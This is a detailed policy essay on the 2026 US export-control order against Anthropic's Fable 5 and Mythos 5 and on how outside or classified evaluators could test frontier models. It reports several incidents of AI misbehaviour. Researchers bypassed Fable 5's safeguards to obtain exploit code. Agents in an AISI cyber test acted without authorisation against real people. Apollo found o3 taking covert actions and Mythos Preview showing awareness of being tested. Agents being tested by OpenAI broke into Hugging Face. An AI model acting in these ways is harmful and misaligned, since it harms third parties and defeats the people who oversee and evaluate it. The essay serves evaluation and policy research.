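On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

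The order, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving it to any "foreign person", even one inside the United States, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). No law required Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

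A security test had prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same code. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it says government testers at CAISI agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

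The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models* reports two conflicting accounts of the events before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused. A source at the company said officials had never raised a national-security concern during pre-release testing.

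Banning foreigners was an odd response to a flaw that an American could exploit just as easily. The letter's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That might justify keeping the models from people linked to those services, but it is a poor reason to exclude British government testers. The Economist suggests that the administration may have used export controls mainly as a convenient way to hurt Anthropic, with harm to foreigners as a side effect.

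The legal basis was also unusual. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can send confidentially to tell one company that it now needs a licence. The essay calls it odd that the department cited a rule on specific military-intelligence uses. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), members of Congress asked what the factual basis for the order was and whether the department had skipped a required public notice process.

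On 26 June, Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. The department would no longer require a licence for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees to use the model, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June, after 18 days, the department lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

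The 26 June letter shows that the government soon stopped treating nationality as decisive. A British engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, while a British government tester with a high clearance might not be able to. The government in effect trusted employers to manage their own foreign staff.

The government did not classify either model in June, so an American evaluator without a clearance could legally have used them. The British institute could still publish what it had learned earlier, and foreign users could get access through a licence. If the government had classified the models, Americans would also have needed a clearance and a need to know. Licensing and classification can both apply to the same model, so a foreign evaluator who got permission from one set of officials might still need it from the other.

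The next such order might affect only foreigners. HSF Kramer, a law firm, reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect information on users' citizenship. In June, American customers lost the models too, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic could separate users by nationality, foreign evaluators would have far fewer allies in objecting to a loss of access.

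### What happened to the outside testers

Anthropic said that the government, the British institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The Economist reported after the order that the British institute had "also been locked out".

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of a House of Lords debate on 16 June, shows that the British government was willing to add little. A minister told the House that the institute had tested both models before launch, that they were now unavailable worldwide, and that her government was in touch with Washington. She did not say whether the institute still had any access. One member complained that the institute had found ways round the guardrails and that Anthropic had released the model anyway, but the minister did not confirm this.

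There appears to be no public account of what happened to Apollo's or METR's access. Anthropic did not name its private testers, so it isn't clear whether either group had been testing these models. Any tester who used an ordinary customer account would have lost access on 12 June with everyone else.

Some organisations, including the networking company Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join the programme that provided this access, but told it after the US shutdown order that it would not get access.

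Foreigners did not regain full access when the controls ended. Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and kept working with the government to expand access to foreign partners. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, which ENISA still couldn't use.

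### Deemed exports

The June order affected people in San Francisco because export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Under the Export Administration Regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

Permanent residents count as foreign under the clearance system but not under the deemed-export rules in export law, so an evaluator could legally show them controlled technology that they could not see if it were classified.

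| Researcher | Eligible for a US clearance? | Would giving her controlled technology count as an export? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen who was born in Britain | Yes | No, if she is in the United States |
| British citizen with US permanent residence | No, but perhaps a Limited Access Authorization | No, if she is in the United States |
| British citizen on a US work visa | No, but perhaps a Limited Access Authorization | Yes, a deemed export to Britain |
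| British citizen in London | No, but perhaps access through a British clearance | Yes, an ordinary export |

These rules can apply to evaluators even if the government has never restricted the model they are testing. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a model's answer can be controlled technology. If a foreign evaluator asks an unreleased model how to build a component of a chemical weapon, and the answer is accurate enough, the developer may have exported weapons information to her. This is more likely to happen with evaluators than with ordinary users because evaluators try to get the most dangerous answers a model can give.

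### Technology control plans

Aerospace firms, chipmakers and universities have managed similar risks for decades with technology control plans, which set out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department's guidance lists six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

A plan for an AI evaluator would need different records from a plan for an aircraft factory. The factory can log who opened which drawing, but a model can produce new drawings on request, so Just Security recommends logging what users ask and what the model answers. A developer that keeps this log can watch the test and learn how it works, which conflicts with the evaluator's independence. The developer and evaluator could ask a third party to hold the log and open it only if someone suspected a violation.

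Just Security also recommends making the checks stricter as access gets deeper:

- Most staff would go through only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Anyone who queries unreleased models or runs weapons or cyber evaluations would face a closer look at her foreign contacts.
- The few people who could copy weights or disable safeguards would face checks modelled on those for a clearance, including questions about money and foreign influence, with monitoring afterwards.

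Under this scheme nearly every outside evaluator would need at least the closer look, because querying unreleased models is the core of the job.

Some work still requires a licence even with a plan. Each application covers one foreigner, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Exceptions let companies share some technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Separate rules cover military technology, and under them the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. A Chinese evaluator might therefore be able to test a model's tendency to deceive people but not its ability to help with certain weapons.

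California law also complicates vetting. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must generally tell that person, get their consent and let them request a copy of the report. A counterintelligence investigator would not want a suspect to see those findings. Under NSPM-11, the June 2026 directive on the government's own use of AI, the government offers AI companies help with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation, but a rejected evaluator might then never learn the reason. Because the offer is for AI companies, outside evaluators might not get this help.

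### Vetting people by conduct and contacts

One provision of the export rules for military technology already lets a company screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries rather than judge them by nationality. Such contacts include regular travel there, business ties and continuing contact with government agents. A researcher who left China at 18 and never returned may pass, while a colleague from a friendlier country who travels to Beijing every month may fail.

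Supporters of this approach point out that many AI researchers are foreign. According to research cited by Just Security, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many of them are now citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told The Economist that the policy was "totally untenable" over the long term, because a company barred from giving its models to foreigners could hardly continue its AI research.

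Requiring US citizenship also guarantees little security. Jack Teixeira, who leaked intelligence from an Air National Guard base, is a US citizen. Criminals sell stolen US identities, a former FBI official told The Economist, so someone who only needs an account can pretend to be American.

Nationality can be relevant even when a researcher has done nothing wrong. A foreign government can threaten her parents if they still live under its control, and it might do so after she has passed every check. American investigators also can't easily confirm what an applicant did in a country that refuses to cooperate with them.

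Invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. Suppose an evaluator has 30 staff, 18 citizens and 12 foreigners, and that one in 5,000 citizens and one in 1,000 foreigners is a spy. The expected number of spies on the team is then 18/5,000 + 12/1,000 = 0.0156. The last column of the table assumes that screening also wrongly rejects one honest person in ten.

| Policy | Expected spies | Reduction | Staff lost |
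|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all foreigners | 0.0036 | 77% | 12 |
| Screen everyone, catching two-thirds of spies | 0.0052 | 67% | About 3 |
| Exclude foreigners and screen citizens | 0.0012 | 92% | About 14 |

Even though these figures assume that foreigners are much riskier, screening alone removes most of the danger and loses a quarter as many people as a ban. If screening caught more than 77% of spies, it would be safer than the ban and still lose fewer people. If it caught only 25%, the ban would be much safer.

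The clearance system uses the last policy in the table. That policy is harder to justify for someone who only sends prompts than for people with access to the weights, especially if the person sending prompts is one of the few who can design the test.

### Whether allies would keep their access

The best evidence of how the United States treats allied testers when no formal export ban is in force comes from autumn 2026. Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1 before the model's release on 1 September, although American organisations got it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's public release at about the same time, so not every American company was refusing it early access.

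Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro, citing Politico, reports that a senior US official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

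Narayan announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. The institute had lost and regained access to unclassified products within about six weeks, and neither change seems to have required a new law or treaty.

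A treaty might make access more secure. Britain and the United States already have two close arrangements for sharing secrets, one for intelligence and one for nuclear weapons, but neither fits a general-purpose model well.

The intelligence arrangement is more promising. It grew out of the UKUSA agreement of 1946, under which the United States and Britain share intercepted communications and the methods used to collect and decode them. Australia, Canada and New Zealand later joined, forming the Five Eyes. If the NSA used a classified model to translate intercepts, it could share the model with GCHQ, its British counterpart, as one of those methods. But the 1946 agreement lets either side withhold a method when its special interests require it, and the June order made no exception for any Five Eyes country.

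Even if GCHQ got the model, the British institute might not. But the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and the two could form a joint team of cleared staff. A private evaluator in London could not get access this way unless the British government hired it. A former British intelligence official told The Economist in June that spy agencies were likely to regain Mythos and that negotiations had already begun.

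The nuclear arrangement is much narrower. The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement lets the United States and Britain exchange nuclear weapon designs and submarine reactor technology. It gives Britain no claim to a model that is merely good at hacking. It might cover a model that an American laboratory had trained on warhead data, but the model would go to British weapons scientists rather than AI evaluators.

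The history of that agreement is also discouraging. Britain shared its early bomb research with the United States during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with every country. Full cooperation resumed only 12 years later, after Britain had built its own atomic bomb and tested a hydrogen bomb. American law let the government share weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress in developing their own.

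Britain has no major developer of frontier models, so it couldn't meet a similar condition for AI, but it is unusually skilled at testing them. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The United States could therefore gain from an exchange in which Britain tested models and shared the results. That gives Britain some bargaining power, though less than its bomb did, because the US government could expand its own testing centre far more easily than Britain could build a frontier model.

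A University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A useful guarantee would need to specify which models it covered, how deeply the institute could examine them and how long it would have. The American side would also have to agree in advance to release the results to Britain, because a NOFORN marking could otherwise make the guarantee worthless. The president could still suspend the guarantee, but he would have to break a promise to an ally to do so, whereas under a commercial contract he could ask the company to withdraw access.

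RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the European Union's AI Act gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them. A developer that wants to sell in Europe has a strong reason to comply. But those powers would do little against a model that the US government had classified and kept for itself, because the EU can't threaten to bar a product that isn't being offered for sale there.

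### Outside testing under Chinese secrecy law

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, would restrict foreign evaluators even more. Its categories of secrets include science and technology as well as defence, so officials could easily classify a powerful model as a state secret. Giving a state secret to a foreign organisation requires official approval, and doing so illegally can lead to a long prison sentence. The rules under the law generally require companies to use Chinese citizens for secret work.

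A Chinese university group might still test a secret model if the authorities selected the group, but it couldn't share the results with METR or the British institute without permission. Foreign evaluators would have much better access to models whose weights a Chinese company had already published. According to RUSI, Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If China declared a future version of Qwen secret, foreign evaluators could keep testing the copies they had already downloaded, but they would learn less about the secret version as it became less like them.

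## Testing a model inside a classified facility

An evaluator who has met every earlier requirement can test the model only on the government's premises and computers. She leaves her phone and laptop outside and can't take her notes home. The government wrote these rules mainly for people who read and write secret documents. An evaluator also has to run unusual software, repeat the same trial hundreds of times and ask experts for help, and the rules make all of that harder.

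### The room and the network

People may handle compartmented intelligence only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), an accredited room or building with controlled entry, alarms and soundproof walls. Special access programs use similar rooms, but a model classified only as Secret might run in a less strictly controlled space.

An organisation can't accredit its own SCIF. Under Intelligence Community Directive 705, the main rule on these facilities, a government official must approve the room's design and inspect the room before accrediting it. METR would need an agency to sponsor a SCIF in Berkeley, so it would more likely use another organisation's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that some federally funded research centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure facilities and suitable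 technical staff.

Visiting evaluators need access outside working hours because long tests run overnight. If the test software crashes on a Friday evening and they can't check it from home, they may not find out until Monday.

The computers need separate approval from an official who accepts the risk of letting them hold classified information. They usually have no internet connection, which is an advantage when testing a model's ability to hack because the model can't reach targets on the internet. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. It had run one cyber challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten of those runs an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering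 it.

The institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) gave similar advice to anyone testing AI agents for cyber work. It recommends using short-lived credentials and rehearsing emergency shutdowns, and warns against relying on prompts or a model's own safeguards to contain the model.

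But the British institute had good reason to give its agents internet access, since real attackers have it. Evaluators in an isolated facility would have to copy the websites and software an attacker would use. Crude copies might make the model perform worse or help it recognise that it is being tested. Isolation would distort the results much less if the model were meant for use on the same isolated network, because the test would then match its working conditions.

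### Bringing in test software

Evaluators need their own software to give the model tasks, record what it does and score the results. Such software often depends on hundreds of open-source packages, which it normally downloads from the internet. In a classified facility, security staff would have to check the packages for malicious code and copy them in through an approved route. A test of hacking ability may also contain working attack code, which virus scanners are designed to flag.

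The first version of a test rarely works perfectly, and each correction repeats the approval delay. Suppose a test needs six corrections, and each takes half a day to write. Outside the facility, the corrections would take three days. If each one also waits two days for approval, they would take 15 days, leaving five days of a 20-day evaluation for everything else.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. Slow approvals could impose the same limits on a four-week evaluation. The agency could avoid much of the delay by letting evaluators edit their code inside the facility and requiring approval only for new packages. It could also approve a standard set of tools before any model arrives.

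### Computing capacity

Rare faults take many trials to find. If a model sabotages code in 0.5% of trials, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − 0.995^n. With 100 trials the chance is 39%, and it takes 598 trials to reach 95%.

If each trial lasts an hour, 598 trials run one at a time take almost 25 days without a break. With 20 running in parallel, they take about 30 hours. A commercial developer could usually find the extra computers in its data centres, but a classified facility has a fixed number of approved machines, and the agency's analysts may be using them.

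Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a shortage of computers. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers need fewer samples to get a statistically significant result. An agency short of computing capacity would therefore have a practical reason to allow more than black-box access.

### Storing transcripts and taking results out

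Evaluators need to keep full transcripts, because a score alone can't show whether a model failed a task, refused it or cheated. Transcripts of a classified model would probably be classified too, so they would have to stay on approved storage. White-box tests produce far more data. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token (a word or part of a word), saving all of them requires 2 megabytes per token. A thousand transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would fill 20 terabytes.

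The agency would also have to keep the exact version of the model that was tested, or nobody could repeat the test later. An evaluator whose contract had ended could not check whether the agency had kept it, or reopen her own transcripts when someone questioned her conclusions.

Taking results out is slower than bringing software in, because a reviewer has to understand what the results might reveal. Someone must decide how to mark each item, remove the classified parts and check the file for hidden data before moving it to an unclassified computer. Reviewing a page of scores might take an afternoon, but nobody could review 20 terabytes of data on the model's internal activity line by line, so the evaluators would have to do nearly all of their analysis inside the facility. They would also need separate permission to publish any result they were allowed to take out.

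### Experts without clearances

Some tests depend on people who will never enter a SCIF. METR's best-known measure is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. If the tasks are unclassified, uncleared programmers can supply those times, and METR could reuse times it already has. But if the tasks came from real intelligence operations, only cleared programmers could attempt them, and those programmers might not be typical of the profession.

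Grading is a harder problem. Suppose a classified model writes a protocol for making a dangerous virus, and only a few virologists could tell whether it would work. Possibly none of them has a clearance. The virologists could write a marking scheme in advance for cleared staff to apply, which would work well for expected answers. But if the model invented a new method, the staff might mark it wrong even if it was the most dangerous answer in the test.

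Experiments with volunteers might be impossible. To measure how much a model helps novices, researchers randomly choose which of them get the model, then compare those who had it with those who didn't. If the model is classified, everyone who might receive it would need a clearance. If researchers recruited only cleared government scientists, the comparison would be fair, but they would no longer be testing novices.

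### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues describe access to a model by what testers can do with it, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts, answers and written reasoning; versions without safety training; safety filters switched on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, performance of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
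| AL2 (grey-box) | Retraining on the tester's own data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, responses of safety filters | Settings for tools and data access, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full access to internal activity, custom training objectives, direct access to safety filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

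They match the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They think developers could already offer AL2 safely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Many evaluators were getting less than AL1, at least in the time they were given. For example, Apollo and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

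Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) shows what a black-box tester can miss. In Apollo's work with OpenAI, the o3 model took covert actions in 13.2% of cases, and in 24.2% when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested. They needed the ability to edit the model's reasoning to do this. Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested in its written reasoning in 0.8% of cases, while an examination of its internal activity suggested 6.5%. Apollo has an interest in arguing for more access, but Anthropic produced the Mythos Preview figures itself.

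A classified facility could make AL3 safer to offer. Charnock and colleagues suggest on-site testing to reduce the risk that a tester steals the model. Smuggling weights out of a guarded building with no internet connection is much harder than extracting them through a remote service. Apollo also expects that sensitive evaluations could take place in isolated environments.

An evaluator might find it harder to get information about a model than access to the model itself. If an agency had retrained a model on intercepted messages, she might be allowed to record its internal activity but not to read its training data, because that would require admission to another compartment. She might then find a strange pattern of activity without being able to trace it to the documents that caused it. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access generally can't replace another.

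### METR's security compared with classified work

METR already handles information about unreleased models rather like a government handles a secret program. METR said in February 2026 that it sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's output, and they use the codename even among themselves.

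| | METR's practice | Classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Who may know | METR limits knowledge of a model to the researchers involved | The government decides who has access |
| Checks on staff | Background and reference checks | A government investigation and continuous vetting |
| Computers | Preapproved devices, a list of permitted software, a private network and some cloud services | Systems the government has approved for that level, usually isolated |
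| Rooms | Staff training warns about poor soundproofing | An accredited space |
| Inspection | Security tests and audits at least once a year, with advice from outside experts | Government inspections |
| Mistakes | A log of slips and near-misses, and praise for careful handling | Compulsory reports, and possible loss of clearance or prosecution |

METR's staff would adapt easily to some of these rules. Their training includes mock questioning and teaches them that even denying that they have access to a model can reveal something, a problem an intelligence officer would recognise.

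The technical controls would not transfer so easily. METR manages documents on Google Workspace and discusses work on Slack, and neither its own network nor these commercial services could hold classified transcripts. Its controls helped it earn a SOC 2 Type I certification, meaning an auditor examined the design of its security at one point in time. The certification might reassure a developer, but it wouldn't accredit a computer for Top Secret work. METR would have to rebuild its evaluation platform on government systems and maintain two versions.

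METR also shares its methods widely among its own staff and eventually publishes many of them. It couldn't freely do either with an idea that came from a classified project.

### Classified testing that already happens

The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the five developers with CAISI testing agreements are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added the other three in May 2026.

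In its May announcement, CAISI said evaluators from across the government may join its tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. It said the agreements support testing in classified environments, but not how many of its more than 40 evaluations had taken place in them. Officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, but it kept testing models internally, according to Hindustan Times.

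The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, ran the best-documented classified test. In April 2024 its staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

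After a year of this testing, the NNSA and Anthropic started building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic describes how they did it without giving each other everything they knew:

1. The NNSA used its findings to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team.
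2. Anthropic built the classifier from the list.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, using examples from the NNSA, so that it didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The only errors were missed concerning prompts, which made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning (0.038 / 0.052).

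That leaves few harmless prompts, perhaps 80, since FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 in total. Even with no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.7%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. On real traffic, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

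The public figures measure only the filter. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude gave the NNSA useful weapons information before the filter existed, or whether newer models did better than older ones. The NNSA needed to keep some of its information classified, so outsiders can't judge how difficult its tests were. The project is good evidence that a secretive agency can help improve a commercial product, but it gives little reason to think the public would learn how dangerous a classified model was.

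### How secrecy can improve a test

The NNSA could judge whether a model's bomb design would work, which no outside evaluator could do both lawfully and well. A grader needs to know how real bombs work, and that knowledge is Restricted Data. An uncleared physicist might be impressed by a design that a weapons scientist would dismiss, or might overlook a correct detail that mattered.

A cleared tester could copy the methods of a foreign hacking group that intelligence agencies have watched for years, while an outsider would have to rely on published reports of old attacks. One reason AISI gave for governments to run evaluations is that they can build national security information into the tests.

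Developers may be more willing to lend a secure facility the most dangerous versions of their models, such as those with the safeguards removed. Testers can then measure what someone who stole the weights could do after removing the safeguards. A model that scores highly on secret tasks is also less likely to have memorised the answers.

These advantages are greatest for questions that depend on secret knowledge, such as whether a model can help design a warhead. They are much smaller for testing whether a model sabotages code or lies about its mistakes. Outside researchers developed many of the methods for studying that behaviour and can use them without intelligence reports.

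### What testing loses without outsiders

A closed group of testers can share a mistake for years. Suppose two teams each have a 30% chance of missing a certain fault. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they use the same software and methods, it might stay close to 30%. A government with three cleared teams that share methods could therefore have much less protection than it thought.

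Outsiders can't easily replicate a secret result or improve a method they have never seen. The Federation of American Scientists makes a related criticism of Executive Order 14409, that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside has the expertise and standing to catch an error.

Even the government's testing rules are hard to obtain. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. Without those documents, outside researchers would have to guess how the government tests models before they could point out weaknesses.

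### Outsiders write the test and cleared staff run it

Outside evaluators could write a test for cleared staff to run on the classified model, so the evaluators would not need to enter the facility. They would provide the tasks, scoring rules and software, and the staff would send back a score if officials allowed it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, has a similar programme for commercial models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes how it evaluates them on blind test data. The government holds the test in that programme, but in a classified facility it would hold the model and outside evaluators would write the test.

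The evaluators would learn nothing about the model beyond its score, so a security officer might accept the arrangement. But they would reveal their whole test to the agency, which could train the next version to pass it, so they would need new tasks for each evaluation.

The evaluators also couldn't tell from the score how well the staff had run the test. A model can fail because it lacks the ability, or because someone gave it too little time or a broken tool. One check is to have the staff test an open model as well. Suppose an open model scores 62% when the evaluators run it themselves, but 41% when the cleared staff run it inside the facility. Something in the facility is lowering the scores, and the classified model is probably more capable than its score suggests.

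If the score matched, the evaluators would know that the setup worked, but not that the staff had tested the right version of the classified model or reported its result honestly. They also couldn't follow up a surprising result with manual probing unless the staff sent them transcripts, which are the most sensitive part of the test.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can keep the test secret from the agency and the model secret from the evaluators. It is a protected area inside a computer's processors where software can work on data that even the computer's owner can't read. Before either side sends anything, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, and a verification service checks the signature. This process, called attestation, lets both sides confirm that the enclave will run only the program they approved.

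*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. Each side created a fake version of its secret material in the same format. A researcher used the fakes to write the test code, and both sides inspected and approved it. The enclave then received the real model and data in encrypted form, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and deleted the rest.

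The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds, so people spent most of the time agreeing on what to run. In a classified facility, reaching that agreement could take weeks.

The trial was very small and used public material in place of secrets: the model was GPT-2, and the data was five rows from a set of biology questions. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a real developer would want to hide. Trask and colleagues warn that larger models, which need many processors, might leak information through the timing of messages between those processors.

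Two years later, a larger group used an enclave to protect a model and tests that were both actually confidential. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google ran the pilot with partners including OpenMined, Singapore's AI safety institute, the evaluation research group AVERI and MLCommons, which develops benchmarks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their prompts or the model's responses.

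The pilot is much stronger evidence than the 2024 trial, but it doesn't show whether the method would work for a classified model. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its 2025 family, rather than Google's most capable system. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that the hardware and the attestation worked as promised. Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from earlier kinds of enclave, and a government would expect foreign intelligence services to try.

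An agency would also hesitate to let its model answer questions that the agency couldn't read. A hostile evaluator might hide a prompt among them that made the model repeat secret documents from its training. The agency could reduce this risk by letting only a score leave the enclave. A score out of 20 has 21 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, which is far too little to reproduce a document. A pass or fail result for each of the 20 tasks could carry 20 bits, and full transcripts could carry millions.

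But classification depends on what information means, not its size. A one-bit result showing that a model can design a working warhead might be Top Secret. Even if the enclave could compute that result without showing the tasks to the agency or the weights to the evaluators, an official could still refuse to release it.

An enclave also needs checks to prove that the model inside it is the one the agency uses. The agency could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, which the enclave would compare with the fingerprint of its own copy. Somebody would still have to confirm that the model on the agency's working network had the same fingerprint. White-box tests would be even harder, because evaluators often decide what to look for next after seeing a model's internal activity, and they couldn't see that activity if the enclave released only a final score.

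CAISI is already studying such methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a joint research agreement on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. For classified models, the clearest advantage of an enclave over giving a test to cleared staff is that the agency never sees the tasks, so it can't train its next model on them. Evaluators could therefore use the same secret test on several versions and see whether a fault was getting better or worse, if officials released the scores.

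## What the public would still learn about test results

Anyone can read an outside evaluator's published findings about a commercial model. If a government classified the model, government reviewers would read the findings before publication and could block most of them. Officials can also withhold a finding from the public without classifying it, and in 2026 the US government appears to have used both methods.

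### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their report on 26 August.

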